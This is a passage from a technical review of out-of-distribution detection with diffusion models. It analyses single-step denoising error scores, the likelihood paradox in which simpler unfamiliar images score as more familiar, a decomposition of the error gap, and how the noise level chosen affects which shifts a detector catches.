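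Real images are an easier case, because the network can use the similarity of neighbouring pixels to identify some of the noise. Ho and colleagues report that L_0 corresponds to a typical error of 0.95 grey levels, while the noise at t = 1 has a standard deviation of about 1.3. By that measure, the network removes a little under half of the noise variance, so much of the random term probably remains.

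Two changes remove most of this variation without any extra forward passes:

- **Reuse the same draw for every input.** ‖ε‖² is then the same for all of them and drops out of the ranking.
- **Subtract ‖ε‖² from the error.** Its average is D for every input, so subtracting it shifts all the expected scores equally.

Either change leaves the middle term, 0.02 (ε · x), as the main source of variation in the example. The score's standard deviation for ID inputs falls from 78 to about 1.1. A single draw then gives an AUROC of about 0.56, and averaging about 13 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.3.

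A second pass with −ε raises the AUROC in the example above 0.999, because the middle term changes sign between the two passes and cancels in their average. A real network isn't linear, so the cancellation would be only partial.

Related problems are well known in training. *Control Variate Score Matching for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes high variance near t = 0 in estimates of the log-density gradient that rely on the added noise. *A Wasserstein Minimum Velocity Approach to Learning Unnormalized Models* (2020) uses a variance analysis to explain why denoising-based training had performed worse than an exact method that needs more computation. It introduces a control variate, a random quantity with a known average that is subtracted to cancel noise, and the two methods then perform comparably. *Estimating High Order Gradients of the Data Distribution by Denoising* (2021) combines a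 control variate with pairs of opposite noise draws. These papers deal with training, so experiments are still needed to show how much the same techniques would improve detection on real images.

At higher noise levels, subtracting the whole of ‖ε‖² can add more variation than it removes. This happens in the Gaussian example at t = 250, where the error contains only 0.27 times ‖ε‖². One could estimate the right multiple from held-out ID inputs, but reusing the same draws is simpler and works at any noise level. The ranking then depends on the particular draws, so it's worth repeating the evaluation with a few different sets.

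### One draw or five

Dauncey and colleagues tested whether more draws help at t = 1 by averaging the errors from five draws per image. They used this average in two decision rules. Their own rule uses the sizes of the gradients in each layer of the network, and the other, a typicality test, flags unusually high or low values. Each test input was a batch of five images.

With five draws, the average AUROC over the 20 dataset pairs was 0.899 for the gradient rule and 0.762 for typicality. Averaging Dauncey and colleagues' main results, which use one draw, gives 0.879 and 0.813. They read this as little to no gain from the extra draws and use a single draw.

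That reading passes over the fall of 0.05 for typicality, which comes almost entirely from two of the five training sets:

| Training set | Typicality, one draw | Typicality, five draws |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| CelebA | 0.900 | 0.747 |
| GTSRB | 0.840 | 0.656 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.730 | 0.734 |
| ImageNet32 | 0.596 | 0.683 |

The AUROC changed far more for some individual dataset pairs. It fell from 0.987 to 0.595 for the model trained on CelebA and tested on ImageNet32, and rose from 0.794 to 0.967 for the model trained on GTSRB and tested on SVHN.

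The paper doesn't explain these changes, and the number of draws is unlikely to have caused them. Averaging over draws reduces random variation but leaves each image's expected error unchanged. It might not help much, but it shouldn't reduce near-perfect separation to nearly chance level. Large changes in both directions suggest that something else differed between the two runs, such as the trained models or the test batches. If so, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the draws, and the gradient rule's gain of 0.02 is equally hard to interpret.

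The test is also limited because it scored images in batches. A batch of five images already averages over five draws, one per image, so extra draws have less noise to remove. They might help more in a detector that judges images one at a time. The test only weakly supports using a single draw, and it gives no real evidence that averaging over more draws does harm.

### Recent one-pass detectors

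Several detectors from 2025 and 2026 apply one denoising step to sensor readings or robot actions instead of images. The closest to the t = 1 score is the detector in *Diffuse to Detect* (2025), which adds one step of noise to drone sensor data and predicts that noise once, using earlier readings as context. The paper argues that the small amount of noise is necessary because the network's output on a clean input is not a useful indication of whether the input fits the training data.

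Boudaghi, Nemati and Zare (2026), in *FirstDiff*, make their single pass at the other end of the schedule, at the last noise level, t = T = 100. They test on five public datasets of readings from servers, spacecraft and a water-treatment plant. Their main anomaly score uses only the predicted noise, rather than the noise-prediction error. It is the Mahalanobis distance between the predicted noise and its average on normal validation data, which takes into account how much each sensor's value normally varies and how the sensors vary together.

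A pass at the last level can be useful only if the noised input still contains some information. Boudaghi and colleagues use the standard linear schedule with only 100 steps. If they kept its usual endpoints, the signal share at the last step is about 0.36, which corresponds to roughly t = 310 on the 1000-step schedule.

They also tried the residual ε − ε_θ, whose squared length is the noise-prediction error. The results below are F1 scores in percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged points that are real anomalies) and recall (the share of real anomalies flagged). The methods' scores differ most clearly from their averages on SMD, a dataset of server readings.

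| Anomaly score | Network passes | Average F1, five datasets | F1 on SMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted noise, Mahalanobis distance | 1 | 92.9 | 81.5 |
| Residual, ordinary distance | 1 | 91.8 | 89.0 |
| Full reconstruction | 100 | 88.3 | 90.5 |

One pass took about 1.25 milliseconds per window of 96 time steps, compared with about 100 milliseconds for the full reconstruction. The average gap between the two one-pass scores is small, and their order reverses on SMD, so these results don't establish which is better. But they show that running the whole reverse process can take eighty times as long and still detect anomalies less well on average.

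In *AnoF-Diff*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2025) monitor the forces on a robot arm as it places a bottle, pries planks apart, fits a socket wrench onto a nut and tightens the nut. They add noise to each window of readings at ten levels, from t = 1 to t = 90 out of 100, and denoise all ten noisy copies by one step in a single batch. This takes as much computation as ten forward passes, but the passes run in parallel. A batch took 0.0023 seconds, compared with 0.1936 seconds for step-by-step denoising.

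The faster method lost little accuracy. For placing, its AUROC was 0.967, against 0.984 for step-by-step denoising. The corresponding figures were 0.965 and 0.992 for prying, 0.959 and 0.909 for fitting the socket, and 0.974 and 0.971 for tightening. Lin and colleagues suggest that step-by-step denoising did worse on the socket task because its errors accumulate, which cannot happen in a single step.

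The score is the average distance between the window at noise level t−1 and the network's one-step estimate of it. At t = 1 this is the unsquared one-step reconstruction error. At higher levels it differs slightly. If the windows at t and t−1 share one noise draw, as the algorithm indicates, the distance is roughly proportional to ‖ε_θ − ½ε‖, so even a perfect noise prediction doesn't make it zero. Averaging over ten levels also implicitly weights them differently from the bound.

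In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns to act from a fixed set of recorded experience, and it tends to overestimate the value of actions that the recordings don't cover. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to find such actions. The network predicts the clean action from a noised action and the current situation. The anomaly score is the distance between the prediction and the original action, and an action counts as OOD if its score exceeds a chosen percentile of the scores on the training data. A second diffusion model checks in the same way whether an action is likely to lead to an unfamiliar situation.

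The evidence for this detector is mostly indirect. Policies learned with a version that penalised every flagged action averaged 91.6 points over nine simulated movement tasks. Those learned with the full method, which rewards flagged actions that look promising, averaged 93.2.

Unlike the other detectors, this one draws its noise level at random. Wang and colleagues argue that errors from several random levels are more robust than errors from one fixed level, because each level hides a different amount of information. But with only one random level per action, the constants from the start of this section no longer cancel. If the data are standard Gaussian and the noise has standard deviation σ, the expected squared reconstruction error per value is σ²/(1+σ²), which is about 0.01 for σ = 0.1 and 0.5 for σ = 1. A familiar action given heavy noise can therefore score higher than an unfamiliar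 one given light noise. Averaging over several levels reduces this problem, and using the same levels for every action removes it.

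## Why unfamiliar inputs can receive lower errors than familiar ones

The noise-prediction error is often no higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, because it depends on how hard an image is to denoise as well as on how familiar it is. Plain or low-contrast images are easy to denoise, even for a network that has never seen anything like them. If the OOD images are easy enough, they get lower errors than the ID images, and a detector that uses the error as its score ranks them as more familiar.

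### The likelihood paradox

Nalisnick and colleagues first found this problem in the likelihood itself, using Glow, a normalising flow. Glow generates images through invertible steps, so its likelihood can be computed exactly. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood in bits per dimension, where lower values mean higher likelihood.

| Glow model trained on | ID test images | OOD test images |
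|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

The difference in the first row comes to about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values of a 32×32 colour image. A model trained only on CIFAR-10 photographs therefore assigns a typical house-number image about 2^3,300 times the density it assigns a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same inversion for SVHN under a model trained on CelebA, and for SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under a model trained on ImageNet. It also appeared in two other kinds of generative model. But the inversion disappears when the datasets are swapped, because a Glow model trained on SVHN doesn't assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to SVHN images. Under the CIFAR-10 model, images of a single colour received the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

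Diffusion models have the same problem. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) used diffusion likelihoods, computed with the change-of-variables formula, for detection. The AUROC was 0.064 for a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, and 0.240 for one trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST. Swapping the training and test sets raised the AUROC to 0.996 for both pairs.

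### The same inversion in single terms

Dauncey and colleagues found that a single term of the variational bound has the same problem, even though it is very different from the full likelihood. At t = 1, the order of the test sets barely depended on which set the diffusion model had trained on. They found the same pattern at t = 64 and t = 512, where they scored images in batches of five to save computation.

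Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, plotted the average loss at every noise level for two pairs of image sets, with each set in a pair taking a turn as the familiar one. Their loss uses absolute instead of squared differences between true and predicted noise.

| Trained on | Tested on | Images with the lower average loss |
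|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | ID |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | ID |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | OOD, at all noise levels |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | OOD at low noise, ID at higher noise |

In both inverted cases, the OOD images are the simpler ones. Goodier and Campbell explain that faint noise is easier to predict on a simple image. On a plain background, any variation between neighbouring pixels must be noise, while on a knitted jumper it could also be texture.

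One of their results appears to contradict these curves. They reported an AUROC of 0.941 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN using the weighted total loss as the anomaly score, although the OOD images had the lower loss throughout. A reversed sign might explain this. Flipping the score would give 0.059 for this pair, and 0.216 instead of the reported 0.784 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, close to the 0.064 and 0.240 that Kamkari and colleagues found.

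Not every measurement shows such a strong inversion. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) lists an AUROC of 0.545, close to chance, for the negative log-likelihood of a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The strength of the inversion may therefore depend on the model and on how one computes the likelihood.

### Splitting the error gap into two parts

Javid and colleagues prove a result about when inversion happens. Let p and q be the distributions of ID and OOD data. At a fixed noise level, the best possible reconstruction of an ID image from its noisy version x_t is D_p(x_t), the average of all clean ID images that could have produced x_t, weighted by their probability given x_t. Let D_q(x_t) be the corresponding average for OOD images. The detector has only D_p, but the analysis also uses D_q.

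For an OOD image x, the detector's reconstruction error is x − D_p, which splits into

x − D_p = (x − D_q) + (D_q − D_p)

The next step is to square both sides and average over OOD images and noise. The cross term vanishes: for any given x_t, the second bracket is fixed, while the first averages to zero because D_q is the average of x. This leaves

E_q‖x − D_p‖² = E_q‖x − D_q‖² + E_q‖D_q − D_p‖²

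Subtracting the error on ID images, E_p‖x − D_p‖², gives the gap between the two kinds of input:

gap = [E_q‖x − D_q‖² − E_p‖x − D_p‖²] + E_q‖D_q − D_p‖²

The part in square brackets compares how hard the two kinds of data are to denoise when each has its own ideal denoiser. It is negative if the OOD data are easier. The last part, the mismatch, is the extra error from using the ID denoiser on OOD data, and it can't be negative. Inversion occurs when the bracketed part is negative and larger in magnitude than the mismatch.

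The mismatch also equals (1−ᾱ_t)²/ᾱ_t times the average squared distance between the log-density gradients of the two noised distributions. At a given noise level, the gap in noise-prediction error always has the same sign as the gap in error in predicting the clean input.

The likelihood has a matching decomposition. Let H(p) be the entropy of p, the average of −log p(x) over draws from p. For a perfect model, whose density is exactly p, the average negative log-likelihood is H(p) on ID data and H(q) + KL(q‖p) on OOD data. The gap is therefore

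H(q) − H(p) + KL(q‖p)

The entropy difference can be negative, but the KL divergence cannot. Integrating each part of the error gap over the signal-to-noise ratio and halving the result gives the corresponding part of this decomposition. The likelihood can therefore invert for the same reason as a single term, although the balance between the two parts can vary with the noise level.

*EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also writes the KL divergence as excess denoising error summed over noise levels, and concludes that the ID denoiser must make larger errors on OOD data than on ID data, on average. This doesn't follow, because the excess error compares two denoisers on the same data. Detection compares one denoiser's errors on two kinds of data, and those errors also depend on how hard each kind is to denoise.

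### A perfect model that inverts the ranking

Suppose every value of an ID input comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. OOD inputs have the same mean but a variance of 0.25, like images with half the contrast. The example uses the noise level where ᾱ_t = 0.5. Signal and noise then have equal weight, so the reconstruction error equals the noise-prediction error.

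The ideal denoiser for in-distribution (ID) data multiplies the noised value by √0.5, which gives x̂ = 0.5x + 0.5ε. The error is 0.5x − 0.5ε, and its average square is 0.25 times the variance of x, plus 0.25. This is 0.5 for the ID data, which has variance 1, and 0.3125 for the out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which has variance 0.25, so the OOD error is lower by 0.1875.

An ideal denoiser for the OOD data would shrink the noised value further, multiplying it by 0.4 × √0.5, and would have an error of 0.2. The two parts of the gap are then:

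- **Difference in difficulty:** 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3
- **Mismatch:** 0.3125 − 0.2 = 0.1125

Using the wrong denoiser increases the error on OOD data, but not enough to raise it above the error on ID data. For inputs with 3,072 values, the total error averages 1,536 for ID data and 960 for OOD data, with standard deviations of about 39 and 24. Almost every OOD input therefore gets a lower error than every ID input, even though the model is perfect.

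Changing the noise level doesn't help in this example. The gap in noise-prediction error is −0.75 × ᾱ_t(1−ᾱ_t) per value, which is negative at every level between no noise and pure noise. The unfamiliar inputs also have a higher log-likelihood on average. The gap in negative log-likelihood is −0.375 nats per value, the sum of the entropy difference (−0.693) and the KL divergence (0.318).

An input of all zeros has the lowest possible expected error, 0.25 per value, and the highest density. Yet the model would almost never generate it, because the values of a random draw are spread around zero and their squares add up to about 3,072. For this reason, two-sided tests flag inputs with unusually low errors as well as those with unusually high ones.

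A different kind of shift gives the correct ranking. Suppose ID data have variance 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, and the OOD data swap the two. Both sets would have the same error under their own ideal denoisers, so any difference comes from applying the ID denoiser to OOD data. At the same noise level, the total error over the two directions is 1.0 for ID data and 3.25 for OOD data. The error can therefore detect unfamiliar patterns of variation but can miss a reduction in variation.

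Real image sets partly resemble the first example. Nalisnick and colleagues found that SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's variance is 11 to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. They say SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. When they moved the pixel values of images from both sets closer to mid-grey, the likelihood rose, as this account predicts.

Javid and colleagues measured the two parts of the gap with trained networks, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data. They trained a separate network on SVHN to stand in for D_q. This network made smaller errors on SVHN than the CIFAR networks made on their own data. The mismatch offset only 18 to 51% of this advantage, so the CIFAR networks still made smaller errors on SVHN than on CIFAR.

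The two estimated parts added up to within 8.3% of the observed gap at all noise levels, and within 1.3% at low noise. This is good evidence that the decomposition applies to real networks and not only ideal ones. However, these were the two most strongly inverted pairs in the benchmark, so the results don't show how often the difference in difficulty outweighs the mismatch.

### When the noise level decides the ranking

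In another example from Javid and colleagues, the ranking depends on the noise level. The ID data lie on two parallel sheets, half on each, and the OOD data lie on the plane midway between them. The ID and OOD data have the same distribution along the sheets, so they differ only in their position across them, where ID inputs are at +m or −m and OOD inputs are at 0.

With a lot of noise, inputs from the two sheets are nearly indistinguishable, so the denoiser's best prediction is the average of the sheets, which is close to 0. This is nearly correct for OOD inputs but wrong by about m for ID inputs. With little noise, the denoiser predicts the right sheet for ID inputs, but it also moves each OOD input onto one of the sheets, which produces an error of about m.

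The exact prediction is m · tanh(ζu/2), where u is the noised position divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and ζ is the distance between the noised sheets in the same unit. Averaging the squared error in this direction gives:

| Distance between sheets, ζ | ID error | OOD error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 m² | 0.17 m² |
| 2 | 0.45 m² | 0.39 m² |
| 4 | 0.07 m² | 0.64 m² |

Javid and colleagues prove that the ranking is inverted for small enough ζ and correct for large enough ζ. Numerically, the switch occurs at ζ ≈ 2.1.

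In the limit of very high noise, the noisy input contains no information about the original image. Whatever the ID data, the denoiser then returns the average ID image, and the reconstruction error is the squared distance from the original image to that average. OOD images therefore get lower errors than ID images if they lie closer to the ID average.

Goodier and Campbell found the opposite of the two-sheet pattern for FashionMNIST against MNIST, where OOD inputs received lower errors than ID inputs only at low noise. The best noise level therefore depends on whether the OOD data differ from the ID data in fine detail or in larger structure.

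### Image complexity and entropy as explanations

The decomposition shows when the ranking inverts, but researchers disagree about why this happens with real images. One explanation is image complexity. Serrà and colleagues measured complexity by how much a standard compression program shrinks an image file, and found that generative models give lower likelihoods to more complex images. If complexity is the cause, test sets should come out in much the same order whatever the training set, as Dauncey and colleagues observed, and uniform images should get the highest likelihoods, as Nalisnick and colleagues observed.

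The model also matters. Kamkari and colleagues trained a flow and a diffusion model on FashionMNIST and tested both on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The AUROC of the likelihood was 0.085 for the flow and 0.952 for the diffusion model. Both tests used the same images, so image complexity alone can't explain the difference.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem make this explanation more precise using entropy. Simpler image sets have lower entropy, and a perfect model of the familiar distribution p gives inputs from an unfamiliar distribution q a higher average log-likelihood exactly when H(p) − H(q) is larger than KL(q‖p). This follows from the formula for the gap between the two averages, so the only question is whether real image sets satisfy the condition.

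Kamkari and colleagues doubt this explanation because it assumes that the two distributions overlap. They find it very plausible that no image could belong to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A perfect model of CIFAR-10 would then give every SVHN image a density of zero, KL(q‖p) would be infinite, and the likelihood would rank the two sets correctly.

This objection is weaker for single terms, because adding Gaussian noise makes any two distributions overlap. The mismatch at one noise level can therefore be small even if the distributions of clean images do not overlap. In the two-sheet example, the sheets never touch the plane between them, so a perfect likelihood would separate the two sets. At high noise, however, even a perfect denoiser gives the unfamiliar inputs lower errors than the familiar ones.

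Le Lan and Dinh point out that likelihood and entropy also depend on how one encodes an image. Dauncey and colleagues calculated how much the negative log-likelihood of 20 CIFAR-10 images would change if the colours were coded by hue, saturation and brightness instead of red, green and blue. The change ranged from 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension. This spread of 1.58 is larger than the average difference of about 1.1 between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so a change of colour coding could reverse the ranking of some images.

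### Low-dimensional geometry

Kamkari and colleagues instead ask why a model that assigns such a high density to house numbers never generates any. They answer that probability is density multiplied by volume, and the region around the simpler images can have almost no volume.

OOD inputs can have a higher density than ID inputs and still be rare, as a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions shows. The ID component is a thin disc, which extends in two directions, and the OOD component is a needle, which extends in only one. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 1 in their long directions and 0.0001 in their thin ones, and that one sample in a thousand comes from the needle. The density at the centre of the needle is then about ten times that at the centre of the disc. A thinner needle could have the same density with even less probability.

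This would explain why the inversion occurs in only one direction. If the OOD images vary in more directions than the ID images, they fill a larger volume, and a high density throughout it would give them a substantial total probability. The model would then generate such images, but in practice it doesn't.

If this explanation is right, estimating the number of directions in which the model's density extends around an input should help identify the misleading cases. Kamkari and colleagues tested this by flagging an input if either its likelihood or this estimate was low. The AUROC of their diffusion model rose from 0.064 to 0.944 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 0.240 to 0.912 for FashionMNIST against MNIST. These results support the explanation, although the estimates for diffusion models differ greatly from those of established methods, so only the order of the estimates is informative.

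The geometry explains how a model can give OOD images a high density while assigning them little probability mass, but not why this happens for images of house numbers in particular. To explain that, Kamkari and colleagues cite earlier work by Kirichenko and colleagues and by Schirrmeister and colleagues, which found that flows mostly capture fine detail and correlations between neighbouring pixels. Many kinds of image share these features. Kamkari and colleagues suspect that other generative models do the same as flows.

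The ranking can invert even when the unfamiliar data don't have a lower dimension than the familiar data, at least in single terms. In the Gaussian example, both distributions extend in every direction, and in the two-sheet example they have the same number of dimensions. Lower dimension is therefore only one possible cause of inversion, though probably an important one for the likelihood.

### Imperfect training

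Lily Zhang and colleagues blame models that fit their training data poorly. For a trained model with density p_θ, the likelihood gap becomes

H(q) − H(p) + KL(q‖p_θ) − KL(p‖p_θ)

Training by maximum likelihood reduces KL(p‖p_θ), which concerns only ID data. It does not directly constrain KL(q‖p_θ), so a model can fit its training data well and still assign far too high a density to OOD images.

Nalisnick and colleagues found no sign that the inversion weakens as models improve, as it should if poor fit were the whole explanation. Their CIFAR-10 model assigned SVHN images higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference.

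Kamkari and colleagues compared OOD images with images generated by the model itself, for which the model's density is correct by definition. A flow trained on FashionMNIST still gave MNIST digits higher likelihoods than its own samples. Inversion can therefore occur even when the model fits the comparison data exactly. But this doesn't show that the density is correct for real images. If real FashionMNIST images and MNIST digits don't overlap, a high density on the digits is still an error, though training barely penalises it.

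A poor fit can make detection worse. Dauncey and colleagues also tested a variational autoencoder, an older type of generative model, whose samples had the right colours but little coherent content. With a two-sided test on single images, its AUROC averaged 0.50 over the 20 dataset pairs, compared with 0.70 for their diffusion models. (The paper's autoencoder results for batches of five appear to repeat those of the diffusion models, so they add no evidence.) The average of 0.50 is chance level and suggests that a poor model loses the information that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, which is different from consistently ranking them in the wrong order.

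Better training might correct the likelihood for image sets that don't overlap, if it could remove the density that models wrongly place on unfamiliar images. But it wouldn't reliably correct a single-term score, because even a perfect denoiser makes smaller errors on the unfamiliar images at some noise levels.

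## Choosing the noise level

A single-term score needs a noise level, which the detector's designer must choose before seeing any OOD inputs. Dauncey and colleagues chose the lowest level, t = 1. They ran an ablation that varied only the noise level and concluded that less noise is more informative. Their results support this for only one of their two decision rules, mainly because that rule does badly at t = 512. In general, the best level depends on how the OOD inputs differ from the training data.

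### The ablation at ten noise levels

Dauncey and colleagues tested noise levels at powers of two from t = 1 to t = 512, out of 1000. At each level they applied both the gradient rule and the typicality test to all 20 dataset pairs, with images in batches of five.

They report that the gradient rule gradually gets worse as t increases, and that typicality peaks at t = 32. Their suggested explanation is that a less noisy image itself contains more information. They give results for each pair at four of the ten levels, and averaging these over the 20 pairs gives:

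| Average AUROC | t = 1 | t = 8 | t = 64 | t = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norms | 0.879 | 0.880 | 0.867 | 0.772 |
| Typicality | 0.813 | 0.842 | 0.849 | 0.819 |

The gradient rule barely changes between t = 1 and t = 64 but does worse at t = 512, while typicality does slightly better at t = 512 than at t = 1. Repeating the t = 1 test with five noise draws moved the averages by as much as 0.05. Only the gradient rule's fall at t = 512 is clearly larger than that, so the other differences are too small to interpret.

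More than half of this fall comes from the four pairs with a model trained on SVHN, where the gradient rule's average AUROC drops from 0.985 at t = 1 to 0.686 at t = 512. On the same four pairs, typicality still averages 0.989 at t = 512, so the error at that level separates the image sets almost perfectly, but the gradient rule does not capture this difference. This counts against the explanation that the noised image has become uninformative.

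Individual pairs can move a long way in either direction:

| Trained on | Tested on | Decision rule | t = 1 | t = 8 | t = 64 | t = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | CelebA | Typicality | 0.764 | 0.882 | 0.975 | 0.998 |
| GTSRB | SVHN | Typicality | 0.794 | 0.712 | 0.478 | 0.512 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | Typicality | 0.781 | 0.868 | 0.923 | 0.982 |
| CelebA | SVHN | Typicality | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.981 | 0.713 |
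| ImageNet32 | GTSRB | Typicality | 0.577 | 0.721 | 0.854 | 0.819 |
| GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | Gradient norms | 0.810 | 0.875 | 0.791 | 0.933 |

The first two rows use the same training set and decision rule. Raising t from 1 to 512 makes detection of faces nearly perfect and reduces detection of house numbers to chance. Over all 20 pairs, typicality does better at t = 512 than at t = 1 on 10 and worse on the other 10. The gradient rule does better on 4 and worse on 16.

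The doubling also leaves the middle of the noise schedule almost untested. On Ho and colleagues' schedule, seven of the ten levels have a signal share above 0.95. The four levels in the tables have signal shares of 0.9999, 0.999, 0.95 and 0.07, so the results for individual pairs include no levels at which the noise hides part, but not nearly all, of an image's content.

### A worked example with two bands

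A small calculation shows how the best level can depend on the shift, even with a perfect model. Suppose each ID input has 30 coarse coordinates with variance 1, which stand for overall layout and colour, and 3,000 fine coordinates with variance 0.01, which stand for texture. All coordinates are independent and Gaussian with mean zero. There are two kinds of OOD input:

- **Shift A** triples the variance of the coarse coordinates.
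- **Shift B** raises the variance of the fine coordinates by 20%, from 0.01 to 0.012.

Dividing the noised input by √ᾱ_t leaves the clean input plus noise of variance σ² = (1−ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t. Noise variances of 0.01, 1 and 100 correspond to signal shares ᾱ_t of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01, or about t = 28, 260 and 675 on the schedule of Ho and colleagues.

For a coordinate with ID variance v, the best denoiser multiplies the noised value by v/(v+σ²). The expected squared reconstruction error on ID data is then

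e = σ²v / (v+σ²)

If an OOD input has a variance higher by Δ in that coordinate, the expected error rises by

(σ² / (v+σ²))² · Δ

The factor in front of Δ rises from near 0 when the noise is much weaker than the coordinate's own variation to near 1 when it is much stronger. Under weak noise, the denoiser mostly copies its input, so it does equally well whatever the true variance is. Under strong noise, it has to rely on what it learned from ID data. A coordinate therefore contributes to detection only once the noise is strong enough to obscure its value.

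Noise also increases the random variation in the total error. With one noise draw per input, the total has variance 2Σe² over ID inputs. At σ² = 1, e is 0.5 for each coarse coordinate and about 0.0099 for each fine one, so the standard deviation is

√(2 × (30 × 0.5² + 3,000 × 0.0099²)) ≈ 3.95

Shift A raises the mean error by 30 × 0.25 × 2 = 15, or 3.80 standard deviations. Shift B raises it by 3,000 × 0.98 × 0.002 ≈ 5.88, or 1.49 standard deviations. The table gives the results of this calculation at all three noise levels, along with approximate AUROCs.

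| Noise variance | Shift A: separation | Shift A: AUROC | Shift B: separation | Shift B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.50 | 3.80 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.80 | 0.97 | 1.49 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 7.63 | above 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

At the lowest noise level, the detector can't detect shift A, even though the coarse variance has tripled. More noise makes shift A easier to detect and shift B harder. As the noise rises, the extra error from shift B grows from 1.5 to 6.0, but the ID standard deviation grows faster, from 0.39 to 7.7, because the coarse coordinates start to add their own random variation.

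Someone who expected only shift B would choose a noise variance of about 0.05, where the separation for that shift peaks at 5.6. To guard against both shifts, they could choose about 0.45, where the separation is 2.3 for each. This compromise is workable, but 2.3 is less than half the best separation for either shift.

Real images have correlated pixels and networks are imperfect, so these numbers don't predict results on any benchmark, but the mechanism may help explain the SVHN result above. At high noise, the reconstruction error approaches the squared distance from the average training image. SVHN images vary less than CIFAR-10 images, so CIFAR-10 images should have unusually large errors under an SVHN model, which a typicality test can detect.

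### Why published detectors use different levels

Other researchers have chosen noise levels from one end of the schedule to the other. *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models* (Le Bellier and Audebert, 2024) looks for floods in satellite images. *TASTE* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) looks for shifts that affect an image classifier. *SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) reports tests on photographs and simulated robots. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) applies diffusion to a classifier's internal representations instead of pixels.

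| Work | Level | Quantity measured | Reason for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Bellier and Audebert | Small noise, tuned | Reconstruction error | ID and OOD images share their overall structure and differ in detail |
| Kozyra and Reinert | t = 50 of 1000 | Log-density gradient combined with the classifier's gradient | Less noise gives unstable estimates; more noise carries less information |
| Barkley and colleagues | t = 300 of 1000 for photographs, alone or with t = 1 | Log-density gradient relative to its curvature | Coarse structure survives while some detail disappears |
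| Järve and colleagues | The noisiest level | Noise-prediction error for several candidate classes | Better separation near pure noise; faster learning there |

These choices conflict less than they seem to, because the detectors look for different shifts, measure different quantities and add noise to different data.

The satellite results show most clearly how the best noise level depends on the type of shift. Le Bellier and Audebert trained only on images taken before floods in Germany and Louisiana. They then tested how well they could separate pre-flood from post-flood images, and images with visible flooding from those without. Their main detector uses the probability-flow ODE to carry an image to a chosen noise level and back, and measures how much the image has changed. With squared error as the measure, small noise worked best for detecting visible flooding, and intermediate noise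 for separating pre-flood from post-flood images. They suggest that small noise suits local anomalies, while pre-flood and post-flood images differ in their global appearance.

Replacing squared error with LPIPS, a perceptual distance based on a neural network's features, reversed the preference. Small noise now worked best for distinguishing before from after, and intermediate noise worked best for detecting visible flooding. The proposed explanation is that a local change barely affects the perceptual distance, so the detector needs more noise to bring it out. The images and networks were the same in both cases, so a recommended noise level is of little use unless the distance measure is also given.

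The tuned detectors worked well on the flood tests. With LPIPS, the AUROC for separating images taken before and after the flood was 0.879 in Germany and 0.945 in Louisiana. With squared error, the AUROC for detecting visible flooding was 0.836 in Germany and 0.869 in Louisiana. The same detectors did poorly at telling one region from the other, with AUROCs between 0.412 and 0.683. Le Bellier and Audebert suspect that, at small noise, the model generalises well enough to reconstruct images of unfamiliar regions. This fits the two-band example if the regions differ mainly in large-scale structure. However, one-step reconstruction error, using the better measure for each model, separated the regions with an AUROC of 0.863 for the German model and 0.821 for the Louisiana model, so the ODE procedure may be part of the problem.

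The measured quantity also explains why Kozyra and Reinert avoid the very lowest noise levels. They need the log-density gradient, which equals the predicted noise divided by −√(1−ᾱ_t). This division multiplies any error in the network's prediction by 100 at t = 1, but only by about 6 at t = 50, where the signal share is about 0.97. The plain noise-prediction error doesn't involve this division, so using it doesn't create the same reason to avoid the lowest levels.

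With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, their detector reached AUROCs between 0.741 and 0.775 on five standard OOD image sets, including SVHN and several collections of scenes and textures. They chose t = 50 empirically, and most of their ablations use the same OOD benchmarks as their main results, so the choice may have benefited from OOD data. They also kept t = 50 for ImageNet photographs at 256×256 pixels, where the same noise per pixel hides less of the content than in a 32×32 image.

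The case for heavy noise is stronger in the latent space used by Järve and colleagues than it would be for pixels. They trained a diffusion model on the representations that a classifier computes just before its final decision. Their detector measures the noise-prediction error given each of the classifier's five most likely classes, averaged over 20 noise draws. It then converts the five errors into weights that sum to 1, with lower errors getting higher weights, and treats the input as familiar if one class gets most of the weight.

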